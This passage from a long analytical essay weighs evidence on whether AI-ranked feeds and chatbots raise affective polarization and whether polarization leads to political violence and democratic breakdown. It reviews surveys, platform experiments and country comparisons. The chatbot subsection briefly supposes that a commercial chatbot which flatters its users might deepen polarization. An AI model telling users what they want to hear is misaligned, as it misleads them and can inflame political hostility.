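The survey also didn't specify a pathway, so experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm, as Saeri and colleagues note. One may have pictured bad medical advice that kills a million people, another a fake news report that crashes a stock market, and a third an authoritarian government that never falls. Only the last resembles any part of the running example. The 12.8 percent averages over all of these routes and covers the whole chain from misinformation to a large harm, so it isn't the probability of any one step. Multiplying it by the chance that polarization leads to violence would count part of the chain twice.

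The survey's comparison doesn't suit the chain either. Its second scenario assumes "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, but evaluating the chain requires a comparison with a world without AI feeds and chatbots. The experts also probably didn't all imagine the same efforts.

Combining the estimates for the 24 risks would also be a mistake. If 18 of the risks each had an independent 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results that way, because the outcomes are likely to be correlated and nobody asked the experts for the overall chance. Without that estimate, readers also can't tell how much the division into 24 risks inflated the numbers. The survey is better suited to comparing the risks with one another, which was its purpose.

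### A procedure for one step

A full elicitation takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to reserve it for a step whose uncertainty strongly affects the result. The procedure below combines the strongest parts of these studies and applies them to the step from democratic breakdown to great-power war.

1. Describe two worlds that are the same until the step begins. In both, the American government loses an important case in 2040. In one it obeys the court, and in the other it refuses and stays in power. The difference should come from something minor, such as one wavering official, so that it reveals nothing else about the country. The question is how likely a great-power war is by 2056 in each world. Give the experts the chain's own definition of a war.

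2. Choose experts who disagree. List the candidates and their published views before inviting anyone, and include scholars who think that a country's form of government has little effect on its wars. This step also needs specialists on China and Russia, because a rival's reaction could decide the outcome, and a few people with a record of accurate forecasts.

3. Give everyone the same summary of the evidence, including studies that found no effect. Try out the questions on two or three people outside the panel, as Mach and colleagues did, and rewrite any that they interpret differently.

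4. Interview the experts separately. Before asking for numbers, ask each one to describe how the breakdown could lead to war and how it could prevent one, for example by leaving the government too busy at home. Then ask for the highest and lowest plausible risk difference, and only after that for a central value. Say whether that value should be a median or a mean. Ask separately for the probability that the effect is protective.

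5. Check the answers against a direct estimate. Suppose an expert gives a 5 percent chance of breakdown, an 18 percent chance of war after one and a 12 percent chance otherwise. These imply an overall chance of war of 0.05 × 0.18 + 0.95 × 0.12, or 12.3 percent. If the same expert's direct estimate was 20 percent, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and the expert should decide which to change. Almost all of the 12.3 percent comes from the world without a breakdown, so that figure is the first to reconsider.

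6. See whether splitting the step changes the answer. After an expert has estimated the step as a whole, ask about it in two parts, from breakdown to an international crisis and from the crisis to war. A much smaller result from the parts may mean that the expert has forgotten routes to war that bypass the crisis, or has not fully imagined a world in which the crisis has already begun. A much larger one may mean that the description of the crisis was too vivid.

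7. Bring the experts together to discuss their reasons, then let them revise their estimates in private. Agreement is not the goal, and some of the most useful results will be disagreements that a particular study could settle.

8. Report every expert's range as well as the average. If half the panel thinks the risk difference is zero and the other half thinks it is 0.10, the average of 0.05 is a view that nobody holds, even if an expected-value calculation needs it. If the same experts judged several steps, keep each person's answers together when running the chain, as in the cyberattack models.

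## Test the step from AI to polarization

Researchers can test the first step of the running example more directly than any other part. Experimenters have paid people to leave Facebook, switched off the ranking of their feeds, and reordered posts while people scrolled. The effects on affective polarization are mostly small, and the detectable ones are in the direction that would support the argument. It is harder to tell what experiments on scattered individuals show about the effects of a technology that reaches a whole country at once.

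### How big is a point of polarization?

The party ratings that define affective polarization in the running example usually come from a survey question called a "feeling thermometer", which runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). With more than two parties, somebody has to decide how much each opponent counts. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, weight the opposing parties by their number of supporters:

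one person's gap = rating of own party − Σ wₚ × (rating of party p)

Here wₚ is party p's share of the people who support the other parties. A country's affective polarization is the gap averaged over people who identify with a party.

By this measure, the American gap grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020, with a fitted trend of 0.56 points a year. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which deliberate attempts to reduce polarization, mostly one-off sessions, narrowed the gap by 5.4 points on average. A technology that widened it by 5 points would therefore be a major cause of polarization. One that widened it by 1 point would match almost two years of the American trend, though 1 point is a small change on a 100-point scale.

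The thermometer is imprecise. Boxell and colleagues compared two versions of the question in American surveys and got trends that differed by 1.2 points a decade. Experimenters tend to combine the thermometer with other questions, such as how smart the other party's supporters are, and report the result in standard deviations. In 1978 one standard deviation of the gap was 26.7 points, so 0.03 standard deviations is about 0.8 points. This conversion is rough, because the spread of opinion has probably changed since then and answers to the other questions may shift differently.

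### Leaving the platform, or only its ranking

The largest test of leaving a platform took place just before the 2020 US election. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid a randomly chosen 27 percent to stay off it for six weeks and the rest to stay off for one. Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.062 to almost exactly zero. Leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.030, with an interval that just includes zero. Neither result is statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. An earlier experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, found a reduction of 0.06 that was also not significant. Because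 all three estimates are reductions, they are still some evidence of a small effect.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of ranking, because people who left Facebook also lost their friends' photographs and their local groups. They also spent about 2 more minutes a day on Instagram and 8 more on other social apps such as YouTube and Twitter, which rank posts too. The experiments therefore measure the effect of leaving Facebook while other ranked feeds remain available.

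Switching off only the ranking comes closer to testing this step. Guess and colleagues did this during the same election in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by showing some Facebook and Instagram users their posts in reverse chronological order. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in polarization. One reason may be that ranking hides some bad content while promoting other bad content. With chronological feeds, users of both platforms saw more political posts and more untrustworthy ones, but Facebook users saw fewer uncivil posts.

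Two related experiments also failed to detect an effect on polarization. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political ads for six weeks from the feeds of some of their 36,906 Facebook and 25,925 Instagram participants.

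All four 2020 studies needed the cooperation of Meta, which owns both platforms. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text. But the project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission", according to *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney.

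Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raise a more specific objection in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* After the election, Meta made temporary emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, which the study of chronological feeds did not account for. The ranked feed therefore carried less misinformation than usual for part of that experiment, so switching it off may have had less effect than it otherwise would. In a statement from University College Dublin, the critics add that a company could change its algorithm to look better if it knew researchers were studying it. The emergency changes matter less for the deactivation experiment, because Meta restored those accounts the day after the vote.

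Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment without the platform's help. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, let its users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers paid Americans to use one or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 finished the study. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on policy and current events. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Those who switched the ranking off did not change their views, probably because the ranked feed had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw after the switch.

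This asymmetry weakens the reassuring results from Meta's platforms, because turning a feed off cannot reveal an effect that has already become lasting. But it doesn't show that the ranking polarizes people. Affective polarization did not change significantly in either group, including the people who were new to the ranking. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and the confidence intervals for their other attitudes extend roughly 0.09 standard deviations, or 2.4 points, to either side of the estimate. If the interval for polarization is similar, the study could easily have missed an effect of 1 or 2 points.

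### Reordering the posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether particular posts increase polarization. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that passed their feeds to a language model. The model scored each political post on eight features, including animosity towards the other party and support for partisan violence, and the researchers treated a post with at least four of them as hostile. Hostile posts made up about 11 percent of the average feed. For a week, the extension moved hostile posts down some participants' feeds and added more to others' feeds.

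Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95 percent interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more ended it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

This is good evidence that a feed can cause affective polarization, but weaker evidence of how much. Both intervals nearly reach zero. The effects were also about the same size, even though one group saw 91 percent fewer hostile posts than its control group and the other saw only 23 percent more. Added hostility may do more harm than ordinary hostility, or chance may have inflated one of the estimates.

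Stray and colleagues ran a larger and much longer experiment, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over the six months around the 2024 election. They tried five new rankings. One promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another inserted news from 95 credible outlets. Together, the new rankings lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and narrowed the thermometer gap by 1.5 points. At the 1978 rate, 1.5 points is about 0.056 standard deviations, twice the effect on the index. The rest of the index measures how comfortable people would be with friends from the other party, and that comfort probably changed less.

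This result may understate or overstate the effect. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people read social media, so a platform that changed its ranking for everyone might have a larger effect. But polarization was one of ten main outcomes, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

| Experiment | Change | Duration | Effect on the gap, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
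| Allcott and colleagues | Leave Facebook | 6 weeks | −0.8 (−1.7 to 0.0) |
| Allcott and colleagues | Leave Instagram | 6 weeks | −0.8 (−1.7 to 0.1) |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Switch X's ranking on or off | 7 weeks | Not significant |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 1 week | −2.1 (−4.1 to −0.2), other party's rating only |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts | 1 week | 2.5 (0.2 to 4.8), other party's rating only |
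| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | 6 months | −1.5 |

The bottom three rows compare today's ranking with a different ranking, but testing this step of the chain requires a comparison with a feed that has no AI ranking. A feed designed to reduce hostility may be less divisive than a chronological one. If so, the 1.5 points combine harm that AI does now with some benefit that it could provide.

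### Chatbots, false beliefs and fake media

Most political experiments with chatbots measure persuasion rather than polarization. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such experiment from August 2025. Participants talked for up to 500 seconds with one of four chatbots, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, all four since superseded. The researchers told the chatbots to argue for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants, or against a $15 minimum wage. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Potter and colleagues, which found that talking to a chatbot could sway registered voters' opinions of the candidates.

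However, a chatbot that makes the same case to everybody pulls both parties towards the same view, which could even narrow the gap between them. Chatbots would widen the gap if Democrats and Republicans used different ones, or if one chatbot told each user what they wanted to hear. Experiments that assign people a chatbot instructed to persuade them cannot show how often either happens. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. In its first study, participants checked political headlines with both a liberal and a conservative chatbot, and in its second, they chose which of the two to use. A test of polarization could use the same arrangement for several months, then compare how participants and people without a chatbot rate the parties.

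One experiment did measure warmth towards the two parties, and its result counts against the running example. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports on conversations, starting in September 2025, between American partisans and a chatbot. The chatbot either spoke from their own side and disagreed with them or spoke from the other side and agreed with them, and polarization fell. The researchers had chosen these conversations because they might reduce polarization, so the experiment shows what a chatbot can do when it is designed for that purpose. A commercial chatbot that flatters its users might do the opposite. None of these experiments followed people's everyday use over months, and it is still unclear whether chatbots increase or reduce affective polarization.

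False beliefs matter to this step if untrue stories about the other party increase contempt for it. Leaving Facebook made people slightly better at telling true statements from misinformation, by 0.042 standard deviations, though this was not significant after correction. For example, they became less likely to believe that the 2020 election involved millions of fraudulent ballots. They also knew less about real events, by 0.098 standard deviations. For comparison, college graduates scored 0.57 standard deviations higher than other people on the misinformation questions. AI can also help correct false beliefs. In a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, a chatbot's tailored arguments weakened belief in conspiracy theories.

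A fake video can polarize only people who see it or hear about it. Stray and colleagues cite several studies finding that most users seldom see misleading or untrustworthy content, which is partly why they added good posts instead of only removing bad ones. That may not remain true. As UTS notes, Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, and the volunteers in such studies may not be typical users. Counts of exposure also miss some of the possible harm. One fake can reach millions of people through television, and people who know that fakes exist can use that as an excuse to dismiss genuine footage of their own side behaving badly. Synthetic media could therefore polarize people more than the feed experiments suggest, but we don't yet have reason to expect that it will.

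### What other countries show

If ranked feeds were the main cause of polarization, it should have risen wherever people use them. Boxell and colleagues combined 149 surveys from 12 wealthy democracies over about four decades. The gap grew in six countries and shrank in the other six:

| Country | Change per decade, in points |
|---|---|
| United States | 5.6 |
| Switzerland | 5.1 |
| France | 2.6 |
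| Denmark | 2.1 |
| Canada | 1.5 |
| New Zealand | 1.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 |
| Australia | −0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 |
| Sweden | −3.0 |
| Germany | −3.7 |

Countries where internet use or online news grew faster did not see polarization grow faster. The clearest association was with polarization among politicians, which could have caused the public's hostility or resulted from it. In an earlier draft covering nine countries, Boxell and colleagues concluded that causes more distinctive to the United States, such as partisan cable news, fit the pattern better than universal ones such as the internet.

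The case against the internet as a cause of polarization looks weaker when the data start in 2000. Since then, polarization has trended upward in ten of the 12 countries, though the trend is close to zero in several of them, and the American trend has sped up from 2.8 to 9.3 points a decade. Internet use is also a poor measure of exposure to ranked feeds, which arrived later, and 12 countries are too few to reveal a small effect. If feeds had added 2 points everywhere, the increase would not be visible among trends that differ by as much as 9 points a decade.

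The comparison is more useful against claims of a very large effect. Germans have smartphones and ranked feeds too, yet the gap in Germany shrank by 2.4 points per decade after 2000. Anyone who believes that feeds added 15 points in the United States has to explain why they didn't do so in Germany. Something like the American two-party system may explain the difference, but then the harm from feeds depends on that too.

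### What experiments on individuals leave out

Changing some people's feeds leaves the rest of their society as it was, so these experiments cannot detect effects on the country as a whole. In the simplest model,

one person's gap = a × (own use of feeds) + b × (average use in the country) + everything else

Randomizing individuals measures a. The effect of removing feeds from the whole country is a + b, and no experiment in the table measures b.

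People who think the experiments understate the harm mostly argue that b is positive and large. A politician who learns that insults spread further will insult people more often, and voters who have never opened the app will hear the insults on the evening news. Journalists face similar incentives. Stray and colleagues expect that a better ranking would do more good if a platform applied it to everyone, because creators would adapt and users who became less polarized would share less polarizing posts. The same reasoning implies that today's rankings do more harm than an experiment can detect.

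They also argue that a few weeks is too short. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary of the experiment on X, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. This is plausible, but the measured effect cannot simply keep adding up. If every week of extra hostile posts cooled people's feelings by another 2.5 degrees, a year would cool them by 130 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Most of the effect must therefore level off or fade. Six months of better rankings also had no larger effect than one week with fewer hostile posts, although the interventions differed. There could still be a separate effect that is too gradual for any of these studies to detect.

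Others think the experiments overstate the harm. The participants used social media more than most people do, and Piccardi and colleagues accepted only users whose feeds contained a minimum of political posts. If such users made up a fifth of adults, an effect of 2 points on them would average 0.4 points across all adults. Researchers also aimed their interventions at the most hostile posts, many of which would appear in a chronological feed as well. Several results are only just statistically significant, and such results tend to shrink in replications. Users may also find what they want without the ranking. According to Fortune (2023), David Lazer, who worked on the first four Meta papers, thinks Facebook's users already look for posts they agree with and the ranking helps them find these.

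In the formula, b could be negative too. If feeds disappeared, politicians might put the same insults into television advertisements, and people might watch more partisan cable news. Part of the harm would then continue without AI.

The argument that these experiments understate the effect seems the stronger of the two, because it rests on a mechanism they could not have measured at any sample size. But it doesn't provide an estimate of b, and the record of other countries makes an enormous value unlikely.

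### A range for this step

Removing one large platform narrows the gap among its regular users by perhaps 0.8 points. Removing the ranking from every platform at once would probably narrow it more, since nobody could move to another ranked feed. But two things reduce the effect. People in the chain's comparison can spend the time on unranked feeds and television, and the average includes adults who rarely look at a feed. About 1 point is a reasonable central estimate for the direct effect.

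With society-wide effects and chatbots included, a defensible 90 percent range for the United States is −1 to 5 points, with a median still near 1. The upper end would be about a quarter of the growth in the American gap between 2000 and 2020, which is large for one technology but not absurd. The lower end allows for the possibility that chatbots calm people down and that platforms adopt rankings like those Stray and colleagues tested. There is about an 80 percent chance that the overall effect is harmful. These figures are judgements, and someone who thinks that feeds have transformed how politicians behave could reasonably put the upper end at 10.

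The invented example treated high polarization as a yes-or-no condition instead of measuring polarization in points. To compare the two, we can assume that "high" means a gap above some threshold, and that the forecast for the mid-2030s is a bell curve centred on that threshold. If the curve's standard deviation is 10 points, about a decade's growth at the recent pace, one extra point raises the chance of high polarization by 4 percentage points, close to the 5 in the example. Over the whole range, the change in that chance runs from −4 to 19 percentage points. If the threshold were far from the centre of the forecast, each point would change the chance less.

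A larger version of the existing experiments would narrow this range only a little, because most of the uncertainty is in b. It would help more to change the feeds of whole towns or regions, chosen at random, and to track local politicians and newspapers as well as voters. Even that would miss the effects of national politics, which every town shares.

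## Test the step from polarization to violence and democratic breakdown

The usual argument for this step is that people who despise the other party will tolerate almost anything that keeps it out of power. They will forgive their own leader for defying the courts, and some will excuse or commit violence. Experiments on individuals give this argument little support, at least in the United States. Comparisons of countries support it more strongly, but it is hard to tell from them whether polarization came first.

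### Less hostility, but no more respect for the rules

One test is to make partisans dislike each other less and see whether they become stricter about democratic norms, such as accepting the result of an election. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood did this in five surveys with 12,341 Americans, reported in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (2023). In four of the surveys, participants played three rounds of a game with partners who supposedly belonged to the other party. The partner could send the participant money, which was then tripled, and the participant chose how much to return. Some partners sent a large sum, while others sent nothing, apparently because of the participant's party. The generous partners made people feel much warmer towards the other party, enough to undo about three decades of rising polarization.

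These participants also became more comfortable with the idea of mixing with people from the other party. But their support for democratic norms and their views on partisan violence did not change. The researchers also showed some participants how their own member of Congress had voted on three issues. People who felt warmer towards the other party judged a member of their own party no more strictly for votes they disagreed with. Broockman and colleagues think feelings about the parties matter little in concrete political choices, because people have more relevant things to consider, such as the economy.

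The game mostly reduced hostility instead of increasing it, and the surveys measured the effects immediately. Three rounds of a game might not change the mind of someone who has grown used to rule-breaking over 20 years of contempt. But *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes* (Voelkel, Chu and colleagues, 2022) found a similar result when it tested three other ways of reducing hostility on 8,385 people, such as having them think of a friend from the other party. Hostility fell, but there was no convincing improvement in attitudes to democracy or violence.

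The largest test is Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu's *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, published in 2024. The team chose 25 short treatments from 252 that scholars and campaigners had proposed, and tried them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. On average the treatments reduced animosity by 5 points out of 100, equal to about eight years of its growth. With so many treatments, the team could also check whether those that did most to reduce animosity did most to improve other attitudes:

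| Attitude | Treatments that significantly reduced it | Correlation with the effect on animosity |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 23 | |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 6 | 0.25 |
| Support for partisan violence | 5 | −0.02 |
| Willingness to vote for candidates of one's own party who break democratic rules | 6 | 0.56 |

The team had asked 98 academics to predict these results, and their forecasts implied a correlation of 0.46 for both undemocratic practices and violence. With only 25 treatments, a rough 95 percent interval for undemocratic practices runs from −0.16 to 0.59, so the academics could still be right about that correlation. The interval for violence runs from −0.41 to 0.38, so they were probably wrong about that one.

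Some treatments even moved the attitudes in opposite directions. Telling people that most Americans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of political conflict reduced animosity by 10 points but slightly increased support for undemocratic practices. A video about countries where democracy had collapsed reduced support for undemocratic practices by almost 5 points but increased support for violence by 2 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans. The video included footage of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which many Republicans regard as a legitimate protest.

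The last row of the table is the best evidence for the usual argument. But a treatment can change how people would vote without working through animosity, so the 0.56 may partly reflect other effects of the same videos and articles. Only the four treatments that reduced animosity most also made people significantly less willing to vote for rule-breakers. All the effects also faded. Two weeks later, about a third of the reduction in animosity and 7 percent of the reduction in support for undemocratic practices remained.

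Results from other countries are less reassuring. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment with about 18,000 people in nine democracies, some of whom wrote down three things they had in common with supporters of their least-liked party. This warmed their feelings by almost 4 points on average and by about 10 in Britain. They became more supportive of that party's right to contest elections and of everyone's right to vote, but not of punishing politicians who break the rules, and their support for aggression did not change. The American participants showed none of these benefits, but their feelings had warmed by only about 3 points, which was not statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence about the United States. *Affective Polarization and Punishing Democratic Violators* reports that in Turkey, people whose hostility had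 been reduced in an experiment were more likely than others to reject candidates who violated democratic norms.

### How many Americans support violence?

Surveys have found that 8 to 44 percent of Americans think political violence can be justified. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) argues that most of this support comes from the way surveys ask about it. A widely used question, from the political scientists Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason, asks how justified people feel it is for their party to use violence to advance its goals. One respondent may picture a shove at a rally and another a murder. The five possible answers range from "not at all" to "a great deal", and researchers often count all but "not at all" as support.

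Careless answers can inflate survey estimates of support for political violence. In one of Westwood and colleagues' surveys, 31 percent of respondents could not name the state where an incident they had just read about took place. If nobody supported violence but those 31 percent answered at random, four-fifths of their answers would count as support, and the survey would report 24.8 percent support. When the team asked about specific assaults and murders and allowed for inattention, the median estimate fell from 18.5 to 2.9 percent. They also found that careless answers inflate the relationship between support for violence and its supposed causes about fourfold, which makes any correlation with polarization suspect.

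Kalmoe and Mason, in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence*, reply that their book had already shown how much the answers depend on the wording of the question. The share giving violent answers ranges from 1 percent, who say they have been physically aggressive in politics, to 80 percent, who approve of the violence of the American Revolution. They also object that the attention test may exclude people who sincerely support violence, because aggressive people pay less attention to detail and are more likely to support violence.

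Westwood and colleagues have the better case on how many Americans now support serious violence. *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, another study, puts support at 3 percent for a partisan assault and 1.7 percent for a partisan murder. But the 80 percent approval of the Revolution matters for the running example, because it suggests that support for violence depends on circumstances. If a government cancelled an election, many people who now reject violence might change their minds.

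Even accurate surveys of support for violence are a poor guide to the number of attacks. In a country with about 260 million adults, 1.7 percent support means more than 4 million people, but Westwood and colleagues count only 48 incidents of political violence in 2019, so almost nobody who approves of violence commits it. A treatment could affect the few who might act without changing average support, or reduce average support without preventing any attacks.

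### Comparing whole countries

The evidence from countries looks much worse for polarization. In *Political polarization and political violence* (2023), James Piazza examined 83 democracies over several decades, ending in 2018. Peace Science Digest's *The Effects of Political Polarization on Political Violence in the U.S* gives the chance that a country has frequent political violence in a given year, after controlling for other factors:

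| Polarization | Chance of frequent political violence |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| Low | 4.9% |
| Moderate | 12% |
| High | 24% |
| Very high | 42.9% |

The chance at the highest level of polarization is almost 29 times the chance at the lowest, but that comparison is not much use for the United States, because no plausible change to its feeds would eliminate polarization there. Moving up one level, from moderate to high, doubles the chance.

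Part of the relationship may come from how polarization is measured. Experts on each country score it by rating whether political opponents treat each other with respect or hostility. An expert who has just watched a year of riots will probably give a more hostile rating, so violence can raise the score directly. The scores can also rise because politicians become more hostile, even if survey respondents' ratings of the parties hardly change.

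Democratic erosion shows a similar pattern. Orhan's study of 170 election surveys in 53 countries found that affective polarization is associated with weaker accountability and fewer freedoms, while disagreement over policy is not. This contrast makes it less likely that political conflict of every kind would produce the same result. But *A new regime divide?* (Gessler and Wunsch, 2026) notes that Orhan acknowledges the direction of causation is open.

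Gessler and Wunsch argue that democratic breakdown can also cause polarization. Hungary's Fidesz party spent years after 2010 remaking the political system in its own favour. In their survey, supporters of the opposition parties felt warmer towards each other than towards Fidesz supporters, despite large ideological differences, and the two sides were divided mainly by their attitudes to liberal democracy. If Fidesz's attacks on democracy caused this divide, a study of many countries would count Hungary as a case of polarization accompanying breakdown, even though breakdown came first. The hostility might also help democracy by uniting an opposition that would otherwise split its vote. A single survey can't show how feelings changed over time, so the Hungarian evidence makes it plausible that breakdown caused polarization but doesn't prove it.

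In *Affective polarization and democratic backsliding*, Somer and McCoy consider the link between polarization and backsliding well established but its causal direction unsettled. They also warn against drawing conclusions about countries from studies of individuals.

### Politicians could explain the disagreement

Hatred of the other party might endanger democracy without changing anyone's principles. Suppose that a voter learns that the leader of their own party has broken a democratic rule. They will abandon the leader only if

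value they place on the rule > cost of letting the other party win

Polarization can make voters care more about their party winning without changing how much they value democratic norms. A survey that asks whether politicians should obey the courts measures only support for those norms. In Voelkel and colleagues' megastudy, untreated participants scored 26.5 out of 100 on support for undemocratic practices, but 52.5 on willingness to vote for their own party's candidates who engaged in them.

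A small change in this willingness can decide an election. If a governing party starts with 52 percent of the vote and 5 percent of its voters switch sides after it attacks the courts, it falls to 49.4 percent and loses. If polarization reduces the defectors to 3 percent, it keeps 50.4 percent and wins. A leader who expects to win anyway has less reason to hold back. Yet this difference of 2 percentage points in the share of voters who defect would be hard to detect in an experiment.

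The megastudy's 0.56 correlation and the Turkish experiment both fit this explanation. Broockman and colleagues' results count against it, because warmer feelings towards the other party did not make participants judge their own representatives more strictly. But those representatives had cast ordinary votes in Congress, and voters may react differently to a leader who tries to stay in office after losing.

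Politicians also shape what their supporters consider acceptable. In one of the treatments, participants watched a 2020 advertisement in which both candidates for governor of Utah promised to accept the election result. The advertisement reduced support for undemocratic practices and for violence by about 2 points each, although it was among the less effective treatments for reducing animosity. In *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms*, Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues (2021) found that hostile partisans favour constitutional checks when the other party governs and oppose them when their own does, apparently because they follow their leaders.

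The same holds for violence. In *When Polarization Turns Violent*, Kopstein (2026) compares riots and massacres from ancient Alexandria to modern India and concludes that polarization becomes deadly when a group fears losing control of the country and the state stops protecting that group's targets. In India, according to research he describes, riots between Hindus and Muslims are more likely where politicians expect to gain votes by letting them happen. Most of his cases are places where violence occurred, so they cannot show how often the same conditions end peacefully. But he also discusses the 2017 white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, where a participant drove a car into a crowd and killed a woman. The violence did not spread, partly because the state was still functioning.

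If politicians matter this much, they are also an obvious common cause of polarization and democratic breakdown. A leader who intends to hold on to power may both call opponents traitors and attack the courts. Polarization and breakdown will then rise together, and calming voters through their feeds would not remove the leader. Some of the correlation between the two across countries must come from leaders like this, but nobody has measured how much.

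### When media lead to violence directly

Media can also cause violence by inciting a few people or telling them where to gather, without first making a whole population more hostile. In the diagram, this is a separate arrow that runs from AI feeds to violence.

The best-known case is Rwanda, where the radio station RTLM encouraged the killing of Tutsi during the 1994 genocide. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated the station's effect by comparing villages that could hear RTLM with similar villages nearby where hills blocked the signal. Villages with reception later had more people prosecuted for taking part in the genocide. He attributed about 10 percent of participation, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the station. Much of the effect on organized militias came from violence spreading to neighbouring villages.

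The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier doubted that the radio was so important. The timing and places of the killing did not match the broadcasts well, and many of the most inflammatory broadcasts came after much of the killing. Straus also interviewed convicted perpetrators, who mostly said that other men had recruited them face to face. The two accounts are compatible if radio added to a campaign that the government and army were already running, since an estimate of 10 percent leaves most of the violence to other causes.

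In Germany, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied more than 3,000 attacks on refugees between 2015 and 2017. In weeks when hostile posts about refugees were common on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a far-right party, attacks rose more in towns where more people used Facebook. The difference disappeared in places where the internet or Facebook was down. Outages happen for technical reasons, so this is fairly strong evidence that social media led to some attacks. However, the researchers had to infer local Facebook use from the followers of particular pages, including one for Nutella. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of how Facebook ranks posts, since an outage also stops people from messaging each other.

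Myanmar involved far more deaths, but the causal evidence is weaker. The army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country after August 2017, following years of hateful posts on Facebook, some from soldiers using false accounts. A United Nations fact-finding mission called Facebook "a useful instrument" for spreading hatred and said the company's response was slow and ineffective. Facebook conceded that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. The mission asked for an independent investigation of how far the posts had led to violence. Nobody has produced an estimate comparable to Yanagizawa-Drott's, and the army might have carried out its campaign without Facebook.

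In Rwanda and Myanmar the state organized the killing, so neither case shows what effect feeds would have where police and courts still protect people. Germany is the closer comparison for the United States, and the violence there consisted of scattered attacks.

### American violence in 2025 and 2026

*Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 8,248 adults, most of whom had also answered the year before. The share who thought violence usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims rose from 32.3 to 35.6 percent. Both figures are far above the 3 percent who support a partisan assault, partly because the survey gave people 20 chances to say yes. If 2 percent of respondents endorsed each aim, independently of their other answers, 33 percent would endorse at least one. One of the aims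 is stopping police violence, and some respondents may regard violence for that purpose as self-defence.

Responses changed little over the year. Slightly more people expected a civil war within a few years, but fewer strongly agreed that patriots might have to use violence to save the country, and willingness to commit violence hardly changed. Which party seems more supportive of violence depends on the survey. In this survey, support was higher among Republicans who identify with Donald Trump's movement than among strong Democrats, but in the megastudy it was higher among Democrats than Republicans.

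The survey closed on June 13, 2025. The next day a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a Democratic legislator in Minnesota, and her husband. In September another gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. More in Common's *From Our Archives* (2026) mentions a later attack at the White House Correspondents' Dinner. It also cites a January 2026 poll in which 67 percent of Americans said violence was becoming more of a problem in politics. More in Common also finds that large majorities still reject political violence and overestimate how much their opponents support it. Kopstein reports sharp increases in threats against judges, election officials and members of Congress, and surveys in which local officials say harassment has made them less willing to run for office.

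Attacks and threats have become more serious while public support for violence has changed little. This fits the view that violence depends more on a few people and their leaders than on average opinion. It doesn't show that polarization caused the attacks, and there have been too few assassinations to establish a trend in deaths.

### Putting numbers on the step

Under the bell curve assumed in the previous step, the gap in party ratings is about 16 points wider on average when polarization is high than when it is low. This difference is three times the average change in the megastudy, so an effect too small for the experiments to detect could still matter.

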